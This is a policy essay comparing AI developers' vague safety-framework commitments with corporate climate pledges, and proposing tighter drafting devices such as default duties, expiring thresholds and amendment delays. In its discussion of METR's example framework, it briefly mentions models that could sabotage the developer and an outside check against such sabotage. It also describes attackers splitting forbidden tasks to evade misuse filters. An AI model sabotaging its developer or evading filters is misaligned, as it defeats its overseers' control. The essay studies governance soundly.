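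Statements about safety are not entirely cheap talk either. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from speakers who can lie freely to speakers who can withhold information but not falsify it. Most framework clauses fall somewhere in between, because readers can check some of them and a false statement can bring legal trouble. The theory of cheap talk fits best where a company describes what it will be willing to give up in the future. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expects some regulators to conclude that Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are "just cheap talk" because companies do not plan to follow them alone.

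### Promises that are costly to keep

A company may also be vague because it doubts it will want to keep a firm promise. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem, called time inconsistency, in 1977. One of their examples was a government that does not want people to build houses on a flood plain. The government can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there, but once the houses exist, protecting them becomes the better choice, and people who foresee this will build anyway.

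One solution is for the government to limit its own future choices, for instance with a law that is hard to repeal. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, pointed out that giving up options can make a threat or promise more believable. For example, an army's threat to stand and fight is more believable if it has burned the bridge it would need to retreat.

An AI developer can make a firm commitment or keep some discretion by making a vague one. The table below uses invented figures to compare the two. A firm promise to pause earns the company 5 points of trust immediately, and a vague one earns 3. A model has a 30% chance of becoming dangerous enough to trigger the promise. If it does, the company either pauses or breaks its promise, whichever harms it less.

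| Cost of pausing | Penalty for breaking the promise | What the company would do | Value of a firm promise | Value of a vague promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Pause | 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8 | 3 |
| 20 | 5 | Break it | 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 3.5 | 3 |
| 20 | 8 | Break it | 5 − 0.3 × 8 = 2.6 | 3 |
| 20 | 25 | Pause | 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −1 | 3 |

A company that would lose little by pausing makes a firm promise and keeps it. If it would lose a lot, its choice depends on the penalty for breaking a promise. If the penalty is light, the company is tempted to make a firm promise and break it later, at least while people still believe it. If the penalty is heavy, the company never makes a firm promise, because it would have to keep it.

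When Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite of the policy, it said it had expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed those safeguards. Karnofsky says people came to see the policy as Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus, whose crew tied him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Unlike Odysseus, Anthropic could always free itself by amending the policy.

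### Separating cost from ignorance

The most charitable explanation is that nobody yet knows what to promise. Anthropic wrote its early safety levels in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not know which safeguards would suit models several generations away.

More research did not always clarify a model's risks. Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological risk produced ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

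These explanations are hard to test separately because the levels Anthropic knew least about were also the ones it expected to be hardest to reach. Either ignorance or difficulty could make the wording there vague. Rost (2026) had a similar problem in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six ways of governing AI, from oversight of sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of leading developers. Some kinds of oversight looked weaker where the AI was more capable, but he could not tell whether capability was the cause, because those arrangements may also have been badly designed for other reasons.

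A better test would use promises that companies know how to write but would find burdensome to keep. Corporate governance is a good source of these, because AI companies could copy mature practices from other industries. Yet in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit. SaferAI suggests that this may be an "adoption problem", unlike the "innovation problem" in risk analysis, where good methods may not exist yet.

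The detailed scores give some support to the idea that companies avoid promises that would constrain their leaders. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but seven scored 10% or less for having anyone whose job is to challenge management. A company can describe its decision procedure without giving up any control, whereas a strong internal challenger might delay a launch.

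Other possible explanations are that frontier AI needs different forms of governance from other industries, or that companies have good arrangements they left out of their frameworks. Even Microsoft and Amazon, large companies with established corporate governance, scored close to the low median. The scores of 0% are better evidence that frameworks left something out than that they worded it vaguely.

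Security commitments offer some evidence that vagueness comes from ignorance. If one company adopted the best provisions from all twelve frameworks, it would score 74% for protecting its models from theft and 40% for safeguards on their use. SaferAI thinks this may be because companies can borrow security methods from ordinary cybersecurity, while safeguards for AI use have no comparable history. Good security is expensive, so cost alone doesn't obviously explain the gap. However, many of the specific security promises describe measures that large technology companies would need anyway, so the promises add little expense.

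Ignorance is a poor explanation for a vague commitment when the company has already written a better one. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework included a dedicated programme for finding new categories of risk. By the time of SaferAI's study, nine companies scored 0% for committing to look for unknown risks and none scored above 10%, although OpenAI could have reused its earlier wording. Google DeepMind presumably still knew which councils reviewed its models when it replaced their names with "appropriate governance function", though it may have wanted to avoid amending the framework each time it reorganised them.

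Which part of a promise is vague can also suggest why the company made it vague. A company that does not know which safeguards it will need might leave them undefined but still commit firmly, as in "We will not release the model until an independent panel finds its safeguards adequate." A company that fears the cost might describe the safeguards exactly but write that it "may" apply them. By this test, ignorance explains much of Anthropic's wording about safeguards for future models. It does not explain why xAI changed "would" to "may" for steps such as contacting the police. A wish to avoid obligations fits that change better.

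Anthropic's rewrite does not fit the most cynical version of that explanation. The company could have filled in the undefined levels with safeguards that were easy to achieve, kept its promise to pause and claimed to have complied. Anthropic says it considered such definitions contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it openly gave up the promise and was criticized for doing so.

Strategic ambiguity is the hardest explanation to test, because outsiders rarely see drafts or learn who objected to them. The merger study could compare successive versions of the text. If AI developers' drafts became vaguer each time another department reviewed them, that would suggest that the need for agreement caused the vagueness. xAI published a draft, but nobody outside the company knows who asked for the changes.

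### Does a specific promise attract more blame?

Companies may also have learned that specific promises are risky for their reputations, because dropping one can bring bad press that they would have avoided by never making it. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it "Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says that almost all mainstream coverage took the same line.

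Anthropic's history allows a rough comparison between informal assurances and a written policy. Several people recall its staff telling them, in various wordings, that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When it later released some of the most capable models available, critics were told that it had never promised not to. Oliver Habryka says the evidence for that earlier promise is mostly private and therefore ambiguous to outsiders, but that for the safety policy "we have great receipts". Critics could quote the policy's promise to pause word for word.

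Still, the vaguer promise did not fully protect Anthropic. Mowshowitz and others cite it as the first of two disappointments, and it made them less willing to believe the company the second time. GovAI also reports a loss of trust, which it attributes partly to Anthropic letting people think the promise was firmer than it was. That complaint is more about how the company presented the promise than about how specific it was.

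Anthropic's rivals promised less but were still criticized. Even after the rewrite, the Future of Life Institute graded their frameworks below Anthropic's. Detailed promises therefore seem to earn a company credit from people who compare policies and blame from people who relied on them. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger. Researchers could describe two invented companies to people and ask which they trust less. Both companies would release the same model without an audit, but one would have promised an audit and then withdrawn the promise.

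Expecting blame can affect what companies write, even if they overestimate it. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy if he had thought people would treat later retreats as dishonourable. He worries that such reactions make companies afraid to admit mistakes. But a company could make a less ambitious promise without making it vaguer.

In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka argues that Anthropic should not have called the policy a commitment if it could change it at any time. He suggests it could have presented the policy as an internal document published for transparency. A company that followed this advice could describe its plans in as much detail as it liked. Anthropic's safety roadmap comes close to this approach. If fear of blame were the main reason for vagueness, more documents would probably resemble the roadmap, with specific plans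 and weak promises, and fewer would leave even the plans unclear.

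## What corporate climate pledges show about vague promises

By the end of 2022, 3,904 companies had set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions, and the deadlines for many earlier targets had already passed. Researchers can therefore measure how much companies gain from making a voluntary promise and how much they suffer for breaking it, which nobody has yet done for AI safety frameworks.

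### What happened to the targets for 2020

Lu, Kim and Jiang traced 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020 in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*. Their data came from the companies' own reports to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental disclosures.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8.5% |
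| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 30.7% |

A climate target can disappear from a company's later reports. In 2017 Finnair announced that by 2020 it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% from 2013 levels. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), its financial statements for 2020 did not mention this target, but the company had set two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

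The researchers checked some of the missing results by looking at 117 companies that had dropped a target for their absolute emissions, and found that 63% would have missed it. If the same was true of all 320 companies with missing results, about 290 of the 1,041 companies missed their targets. That is 28%, more than three times the share that admitted doing so. This estimate is rough because the other targets may have been easier or harder to meet.

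These companies could escape their promises without vague wording. Finnair's target had a number, a starting year and a deadline, so anyone with the data could have checked whether the company had met it, but nobody required Finnair to announce the result.

The media covered only three of the 88 failures that companies reported. The published version of the study, *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals after a failure. Yet media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved significantly when companies first announced the targets. If companies benefit from announcing a target and face almost no penalty for missing it, they have little reason to promise only what they expect to deliver.

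Companies that admitted missing their targets ran a greater risk of bad press. Lu and her colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies, and only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure. All three companies that attracted media coverage were among those 26, a rate of about one in nine, compared with none of the other 62. Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets* names the three as FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. Shares in the first two fell relative to the market after the articles appeared, and both companies later received shareholder proposals about the environment. Three cases are weak evidence of the size of the penalty, but a manager who had read about them might well decide not to disclose a missed target. Anthropic runs a similar risk when it publishes the safety goals it has missed.

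### Measuring vagueness with a language model

In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives* (2024), Bingler, Kraus and colleagues tried to measure vague promises on a large scale. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, on about two million paragraphs of news, research abstracts and company reports. They then used it to find climate commitments in 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 and to sort them into specific and non-specific ones. Their "cheap talk index" is the non-specific share:

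cheap talk index = non-specific commitments ÷ all commitments

A report with 40 commitments, 26 of them non-specific, would score 0.65. Bingler and colleagues found that climate commitments grew by nearly 20% over the decade and cheap talk by almost 80%.

They also compared companies involved in three climate initiatives, using regressions that allowed for differences between countries and sectors:

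- Climate Action 100+, in which investors press selected companies to act, went with an index about 4 to 6 percentage points lower.
- Public support for the TCFD, a set of voluntary guidelines on climate disclosure, went with an index about 4 points higher.
- Targets checked by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which assesses whether a company's plans are in line with climate goals, made no clear difference.

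The results suggest that companies write more specifically when someone influential keeps questioning them, and that signing a set of principles is not enough. They do not prove that the initiatives caused these differences.

The link with emissions is less certain. From 2017 to 2020, total emissions grew faster at companies with a higher index, but this relationship did not hold over the whole period from 2010. *Do firms walk the climate talk* (Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues, 2024) found that, across 4,921 companies, managers' discussion of climate issues on earnings calls predicted later cuts in emissions. The two findings are compatible because the first study measured how vague companies' commitments were, while the second measured how much managers talked about climate issues.

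The index also depends on telling specific paragraphs from vague ones, which people find hard. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human labellers who supplied the examples barely agreed on which paragraphs were specific, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In a retest reported in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2025), a fine-tuned language model scored about 77% on this task and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 72%, with overlapping margins of error.

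One of the disputed paragraphs came from an investment company that used "red lines" to exclude the worst environmental performers from a range of funds. A reader could call the paragraph specific because it describes a real procedure, but it does not state where the lines are. Many clauses in AI safety frameworks likewise describe a real procedure without giving its thresholds. An index like this would be a poor way to rank AI developers, because random labelling errors partly cancel out over thousands of reports but would not over a dozen frameworks.

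### A headline pledge and what it covers

NewClimate Institute, a climate research group, reads far fewer documents but much more closely. It checks which emissions each pledge includes, how the company plans to cut them and whether the plan would change its business. The latest edition of its report, *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025), found that none of the 20 companies it rated had a climate strategy of "reasonable" or "high" integrity. Its retrospective, *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026), reports that no company has received an overall "high" rating in any of the four editions.

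One of the 20 was JBS, a Brazilian company and the world's largest meatpacker. In 2021 it promised net-zero emissions by 2040, meaning that it would cut or offset everything it emitted. Its description of that target became steadily weaker:

| When | How JBS described the 2040 target |
|---|---|
| 2021 | A "commitment" and a "pledge", with the slogan "anything less is not an option" |
| January 2025 | "Never a promise" but an "aspiration" |
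| November 2025 | A "goal", under a settlement with New York's attorney general |
| 2026 | Dropped for the supply chain |

The early wording comes from Eschenbacher, Magalhaes and Jessop (2025), in *Brazilian meatpacker JBS says net-zero emissions pledge was 'never a promise'*, and the settlement terms come from Sustainable Food Business' *JBS abandons net zero target*.

The pledge's scope mattered even more than its wording. ESG Today's *World's Largest Beef Producer JBS Drops Supply Chain Net Zero Goal* reports that more than 90% of JBS's emissions come from its wider value chain, mostly from the goods and services it buys. A goal limited to its own operations therefore covers less than a tenth of them. Observers disagreed about how much the original pledge covered. Eschenbacher and colleagues describe it as covering all the company's emissions, while the campaign group Mighty Earth objects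 in its *CEO Note* that the pledge focused on operations that cause only 2–3% of them.

New York's attorney general argued that JBS set its precise-sounding target of net zero by 2040 before it had calculated its emissions. If so, the company could not have known how hard the promise would be to keep. An AI developer is in a similar position when it promises to contain the risk from models it has not yet built, though JBS could have measured its existing emissions first.

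A pledge can also cover the right emissions but count them in a misleading way. Suppose a data centre uses 12 units of electricity by day and 12 by night, and its owner buys 24 units of solar power, all generated by day. Counted over a year, the centre runs entirely on renewable energy, although the half of its electricity used at night may come from gas. NewClimate Institute praises Google and Microsoft for starting to match their electricity use with clean power hour by hour, but judges that outdated accounting still undermines large technology companies' targets.

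### Validators, courts and legislators

The first attempt to tighten climate pledges was voluntary validation. According to DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025*, 14.2% of listed companies worldwide had targets validated by the SBTi in 2025, up from 9.3% a year earlier. But NewClimate Institute finds that validation bodies often approve a strategy without dealing with its structural flaws, so the rigor of a check depends on the validator's standard.

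Courts have been harder on vague wording. In March 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled on the airline KLM's advertisements in a class action brought by the campaign group Fossielvrij. It objected that KLM based environmental claims on "vague and general statements". According to Kennedys' *Dutch court rules KLM advertising campaign was “greenwashing”*, the court found 15 of 19 claims misleading, partly because KLM had exaggerated the benefits of measures that reduced environmental harm only marginally. American investors often lose lawsuits over company statements that are too general to disprove, but in this case the generality helped the claimants.

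The ruling cost KLM little. Fodor's *Dutch court rules KLM misled customers about sustainability* reports that the court ordered nothing beyond legal fees of about €18,000, because KLM had already stopped using the advertisements. JBS's settlement also cost it little. The company agreed to put $1.1 million into climate-friendly farming in New York.

The European Union has since written stricter rules into consumer law. Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, combines broad principles with a blacklist of banned practices (Packaging Europe describes the design). Ma, in *ECGT green claims directive*, sets out what this means for companies that sell to consumers:

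- They may not call a product "green" or "eco-friendly" without proof of excellent environmental performance or a recognised certification.
- They may not call a product "carbon neutral" because they have bought offsets.
- They need an independently verified plan with measurable, dated milestones before they advertise a future target such as net zero.

The third rule leaves companies free to choose their targets but makes them show how they will meet them. Anthropic's safety roadmap already has dated milestones, but a rule like this would require someone other than the company to check the plan too. Baker McKenzie's *European Union regime for corporate green claims* (2025) warns that the regime may also apply to voluntary reports and climate targets. It is too early to know whether the directive will make climate pledges more accurate or just rarer. C2C Certified (2026), a certification body,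 describes a separate proposal for a Green Claims Directive as withdrawn.

### Withdrawal and silence

Some of the most prominent promises collapsed while these rules were pending. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021, had nearly 150 members at its peak. Large banks began leaving in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election and amid claims by some American lawmakers that membership broke antitrust law. The alliance loosened its membership requirements in 2025, but the remaining members voted to close it that October, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). That month, a similar group for asset managers stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg Law, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025).

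A company can leave a climate alliance and still keep its targets. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* found that Wells Fargo had abandoned its 2030 and 2050 goals, while the other five major US banks had kept theirs. More generally, Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) reports that the number of net-zero targets was still growing and that rollbacks "remain the exception".

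Other companies have stopped talking about their environmental record to avoid legal and reputational trouble, a practice Calamai and colleagues call "greenhushing". DevelopmentAid argues that most companies are quietly doing more, but its figures on validated targets measure promises rather than emissions. Silence makes it hard to tell a company that is still working towards its target from one that has given up. Lu told Trellis that a company might miss a target because it lacked government support for some technology, and nobody can learn from that if the company drops the target without saying so.

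Much of the banks' retreat was due to politics rather than stricter scrutiny of wording. The evidence that scrutiny makes companies go quiet is mostly indirect. It consists of the small number that admitted failure, the bad press three of them received, and the legal risk of saying too much. AI developers have similar incentives, but California requires the large ones to publish a framework, so they are more likely to become vague than silent.

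### How far the comparison holds

The biggest difference between climate pledges and AI safety frameworks is that people can count emissions afterwards. Companies' emissions records allowed researchers to work out that 63% of the dropped targets they checked would have failed. An AI developer that neglects its safeguards may leave no such record until a disaster happens.

If good safeguards kept the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and poor ones let it rise to 3% (both figures are invented), a careful developer would have a 95% chance of going five years without a catastrophe, and a careless one would still have an 86% chance. An observer could therefore learn very little from five years without a catastrophe about which developer was careful. A company that misses an emissions target can also make further cuts later, whereas an AI developer may have no chance to correct its mistake.

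Some promises in a safety framework are much more like an emissions target. Anyone can check whether a risk report appeared on time, and an auditor with access could count how many tests a company ran. For these promises, the 2020 targets are a useful warning that even an exact deadline has little effect if the company can stop mentioning it. They are a much weaker guide to promises to keep risk low.

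Secrecy is a greater obstacle in AI than in climate reporting. Many companies voluntarily send their emissions data to CDP, and analysts can estimate emissions that a company does not report. Outsiders have no comparable way to estimate what an unreleased model can do, and even METR could not publish much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic.

There are few AI developers, however, so their broken promises are easier to notice. Journalists could overlook 88 failures among more than a thousand companies, but newspapers around the world reported it when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The finding that missed targets go unpunished may therefore not apply to the leading AI companies, at least for failures that become public. With only a dozen frameworks, researchers also can't use statistics to separate the effect of wording from other differences between companies.

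Competition also matters more for AI promises than for climate pledges. If one airline burns less fuel, the atmosphere benefits even if its rivals do nothing, although some passengers may switch to them. People disagree more about whether it would help for one AI developer to pause alone. This gives developers a stronger reason to make their promises jointly, but the banks' experience suggests that competitors who do so may be accused of breaking antitrust law.

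## How commitments could be written more tightly

Companies escaped many of their 2020 climate targets by no longer reporting on them, even though the targets had exact numbers and dates. A tighter safety framework therefore needs more than exact numbers. It also has to state who decides hard cases, what happens when a number goes out of date, and how quickly the company can rewrite a commitment. A company can settle these points without knowing what its future models will be able to do.

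### METR's example framework

The most complete template is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which any company may copy. METR wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the EU's code of practice and, since November 2025, on California's SB 53. METR does not present the text as ideal and warns that the listed safeguards may not be enough.

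The central clause is much firmer than anything in Anthropic's current policy. If the developer finds that a risk is unacceptable, or soon may be, it "will not proceed with the development", sale or use of the model until further safeguards make the risk acceptable. It will also restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

"Acceptable" remains open to interpretation. METR took the word from the EU code, which asks for "appropriate" safeguards that keep risks "acceptable", as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) shows. But the code also requires measurable tiers of risk, without prescribing them, and METR suggests some:

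| Risk | When a model reaches the tier |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, lower tier | It solves, half the time, challenges that take a typical expert 8 hours |
| Cyberattacks, higher tier | It does the same for 40-hour challenges |
| Automated AI research | It completes, half the time, projects that take experts at least 40 hours, or speeds up AI development as much as doubling the speed of every researcher would |
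| Chemical and biological weapons | It scores about as well on relevant tests as three named models from 2025 |
| Manipulation | Left blank for the developer to fill in |

The second test for automated research uses the meaning of "doubling" that Anthropic rejected, a doubling of researchers' productivity. This is a lower bar than doubling progress, because progress also depends on computing power, so doubling productivity would less than double progress.

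The biological tier puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developers of the three named models had strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. METR presumes that any model with similar scores is also dangerous unless new evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise. A developer with ambiguous results would therefore have to add safeguards.

Between August and November 2025, METR raised its own threshold for automated research from 8 hours to 40. It also raised the security required at this tier, from a level meant to stop most attackers to one meant to stop sophisticated state-backed attackers. In its change log, METR mentions only that it defined the tiers "more clearly" and doesn't explain the fivefold increase.

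### What formal standards add

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford-led comparison, set five companies' frameworks beside international standards for risk management, such as ISO 31000. They do not offer model clauses, but they recommend that future standards for frontier AI require a developer to:

- justify each threshold and link it to the severity and likelihood of harm
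- list in advance the decisions that an assessment can lead to, such as proceeding, strengthening safeguards, stopping development or withholding release
- define what triggers the involvement of outside experts
- record how it dealt with uncertain or insufficient evidence
- state the baseline, if it counts only marginal risk

Aviation, a mature industry, has an accepted numerical limit on risk of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Regulators can compare that limit with a long record of flights and accidents. AI developers have no such record for biological attacks, so a similar limit would be mostly guesswork for now.

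A list of possible decisions is easier to adopt. Meta's framework already links its risk thresholds to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. A company with such a list cannot end an assessment by promising to "continue monitoring the situation".

Ziosi and colleagues find formal standards abstract, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years, long enough for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced. Company frameworks are better in some respects. For example, some use early signs of danger to trigger deeper testing, which general standards rarely do.

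### Six drafting devices

A company could replace a soft verb with a default duty, promising to take a step unless it publishes its reasons for not taking it. xAI, for instance, could write that it will shut down a system that makes a catastrophe more likely, or explain within a day why it has not. It could still make an exception in an emergency, but it would have to explain the exception. METR's presumption about biological risk works in a similar way. A company could evade the duty by publishing the same generic reason each time, so the clause should specify what the reasons must cover, such as the evidence and the alternatives considered.

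Expiry dates address the complaint that numerical thresholds become obsolete. A company might set a threshold of 50% on some test for six months and then have to renew or replace it. The company would have a reason to keep its tests current if stronger safeguards applied until it set a new threshold, whereas it would gain by doing nothing if the old one simply lapsed.

METR's example contains a deadline of this kind. A developer may assess a model less thoroughly if it is no riskier than an older model with an established safety record. If the older model no longer qualifies, the developer has six months to find another comparison or do a full assessment. A company could still renew an outdated number without much thought, unless each renewal required new evidence.

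Anthropic already uses the third device, a minimum safeguard that stays in place until the company has a better one. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain "equally or more robust measures over time". This lets a company replace old technology. But the company could justify switching to a weaker filter by comparing the two only on attacks that favour the new one, or it could keep the filter and weaken another layer of protection that the promise does not cover.

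Someone other than the company needs to settle disputes about what a framework means. Nobody had clear authority to decide what OpenAI's clause on GPT-5.3-Codex required, and at Anthropic a company officer interprets the policy. A framework could name an outside body to interpret terms such as "large-scale" and "significantly". The company might choose a friendly body or never send it a question, but avoiding questions would be harder if directors and staff could refer them too. METR's example has a related check. Before a company uses a model that can automate AI research, a third-party organisation should approve the argument that the model will not sabotage the company.

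A company can undo any commitment in its framework by amending it. Requiring a delay before weakening amendments take effect would limit that power. METR's example has no such delay and, like SB 53, gives the company 30 days after a change to publish it. It does require changes to be approved by both an audit function that does not report to the chief executive and a board-level committee or other independent body.

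With a 90-day delay on changes that loosen a commitment, Anthropic could not have used its narrower security standard of 14 May 2025 until 12 August. It would have had to meet the old standard to release Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, or release the model later. Companies could try to avoid the delay by calling a change a clarification. Applying the delay whenever the new text allows anything the old text forbade would help prevent this. The delay must also apply to its own repeal, or a company could remove it and weaken a safeguard the next day.

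The last device is a fixed minimum that limits how far a careless rival can lower a company's protection. OpenAI's competitor clause requires it only to remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI could add, for example, that it will never remove its misuse filters or monitoring, whatever others do. It could still get around this minimum by counting rivals' models as part of the "baseline risk" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework would therefore also have to state that a rival's conduct can justify weaker protection only under the competitor clause.

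### Redrafting one clause

One of the loosest promises in Anthropic's policy concerns the safeguards it describes in its risk reports. The hypothetical redraft below covers only filters against misuse, for simplicity. It would matter most for filters against cyberattacks and other misuse that Anthropic's firmer promise about chemical and biological weapons does not cover.

| Version | Wording | Conduct it newly excludes |
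|---|---|---|
| Current | Anthropic will keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations" | Making a noteworthy change and never reporting it |
| Step 1 | "We will keep every listed filter in use. If we depart from this, we will publish what we changed and why within seven days." | Weakening a filter in March and disclosing it in August |
| Step 2 | "We will replace a listed filter only with one that stops at least as many attacks in test T. If a filter fails and we have no such replacement, we will suspend the service it protects." | Running a weaker filter for a month, even with published reasons |
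| Step 3 | "Reviewer R will run test T and decide whether a replacement passes. T expires after six months, or earlier if R finds that it no longer reflects real attacks. Until R approves a new test, we will keep every listed filter." | Approving its own replacement, or relying on an outdated test |

Each step keeps the duties from the steps before it, except that step 2 permits a narrower range of departures than step 1. Step 1 needs no technical knowledge, since the company promises only to be open about what it does. Step 2 needs a way to compare two filters, but not a prediction about future models. Step 3 adds little to the company's day-to-day duties, but the company no longer gets to decide whether it has met them.

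### What happens when the test becomes obsolete

Suppose test T consists of 1,000 known attacks. The current filter stops 960 of them and a cheaper one stops 970. Attackers then learn to split a forbidden task into several innocent-looking requests. Against 1,000 of these new attacks, the current filter stops 600 and the cheaper one stops only 200. All figures are invented.

Under step 2, the company could switch to the cheaper filter because it does better on T. The company would keep its promise while making its model much easier to misuse. Under step 3, R could declare T obsolete, and the company would then have to keep the current filter until R approved a test that included the new attacks.

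METR planned for a similar surprise in its tier for models that could sabotage a company. The threshold depends partly on the length of the tasks a model can complete. But a model also reaches the tier, and the stricter safeguards apply, if there is evidence that task length no longer predicts what models can do on their own.

Step 3 works less well in two other respects. The current filter still lets through 400 of the 1,000 new attacks, and the clause doesn't oblige the company to improve it. The clause could also block an improvement. A third filter that stopped 900 of the new attacks but only 955 of the old ones would fail test T. The company could run both filters together, which would cost more, or wait for R to approve a new test. A 30-day deadline for R would shorten the wait, and a separate duty to respond to new kinds of attack would address the first problem.

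### Objections

These devices cost money, especially outside reviewers and repeated tests, but comparing filters may be fairly cheap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system the company built to attack its own biological weapons filters, and a reviewer could run something similar on an old filter and its replacement. Several companies could also share a test and split the cost of writing it. The EU code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for effort in proportion to the risk. METR's example exempts models weaker than a freely downloadable one from its security requirements, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

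False confidence is harder to avoid. A filter that passes test T may look safe to people who have never seen T, and METR warns that benchmark scores do not translate clearly into real-world harm. METR's example offers a partial remedy by requiring a developer that justifies releasing a model to also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Readers would then know what to watch for, except for dangers the developer had not thought of.

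The redraft could also make Anthropic less candid, because the company would have a reason to describe fewer filters in its risk reports if every one it described became binding. The redraft therefore covers only "listed" filters. Anthropic could keep a binding list and describe its other filters as freely as it does now. It would have an incentive to keep the list short, but people could see what was on it, and removing an item would count as a weakening amendment.

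Stricter drafting might discourage companies from publishing frameworks. Large developers in California must now publish them, but they could respond by promising less, as long as they meet the legal minimum. A company that worries about unforeseen problems could start with default duties and expiry dates, which leave it the most room to change course.

### What a company could adopt alone

A company could adopt four of the devices immediately: default duties, expiring numbers, minimum safeguards and a delay on amendments. It could also set its own limit on competitor clauses, though it might struggle to keep to it if its rivals had none. An industry-wide limit would need a law, or an agreement that did not break antitrust rules.

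A delay before amendments take effect is the best place for a company to start, because it protects all the other promises. In a voluntary policy, the delay would itself be only a promise. If the company put it in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California's attorney general could probably treat a change that took effect early as a failure to follow that framework.

An outside interpreter of a company's framework needs another organisation's consent, and probably funding that the company cannot cut off after a ruling it dislikes. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust already approves the reviewers of risk reports and could choose an interpreter in the same way. The company could still ignore the interpreter's rulings unless a contract or a law made them binding. In Europe, the AI Office can already challenge a company's view of what the AI Act requires, but no public body has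 that role for voluntary frameworks.
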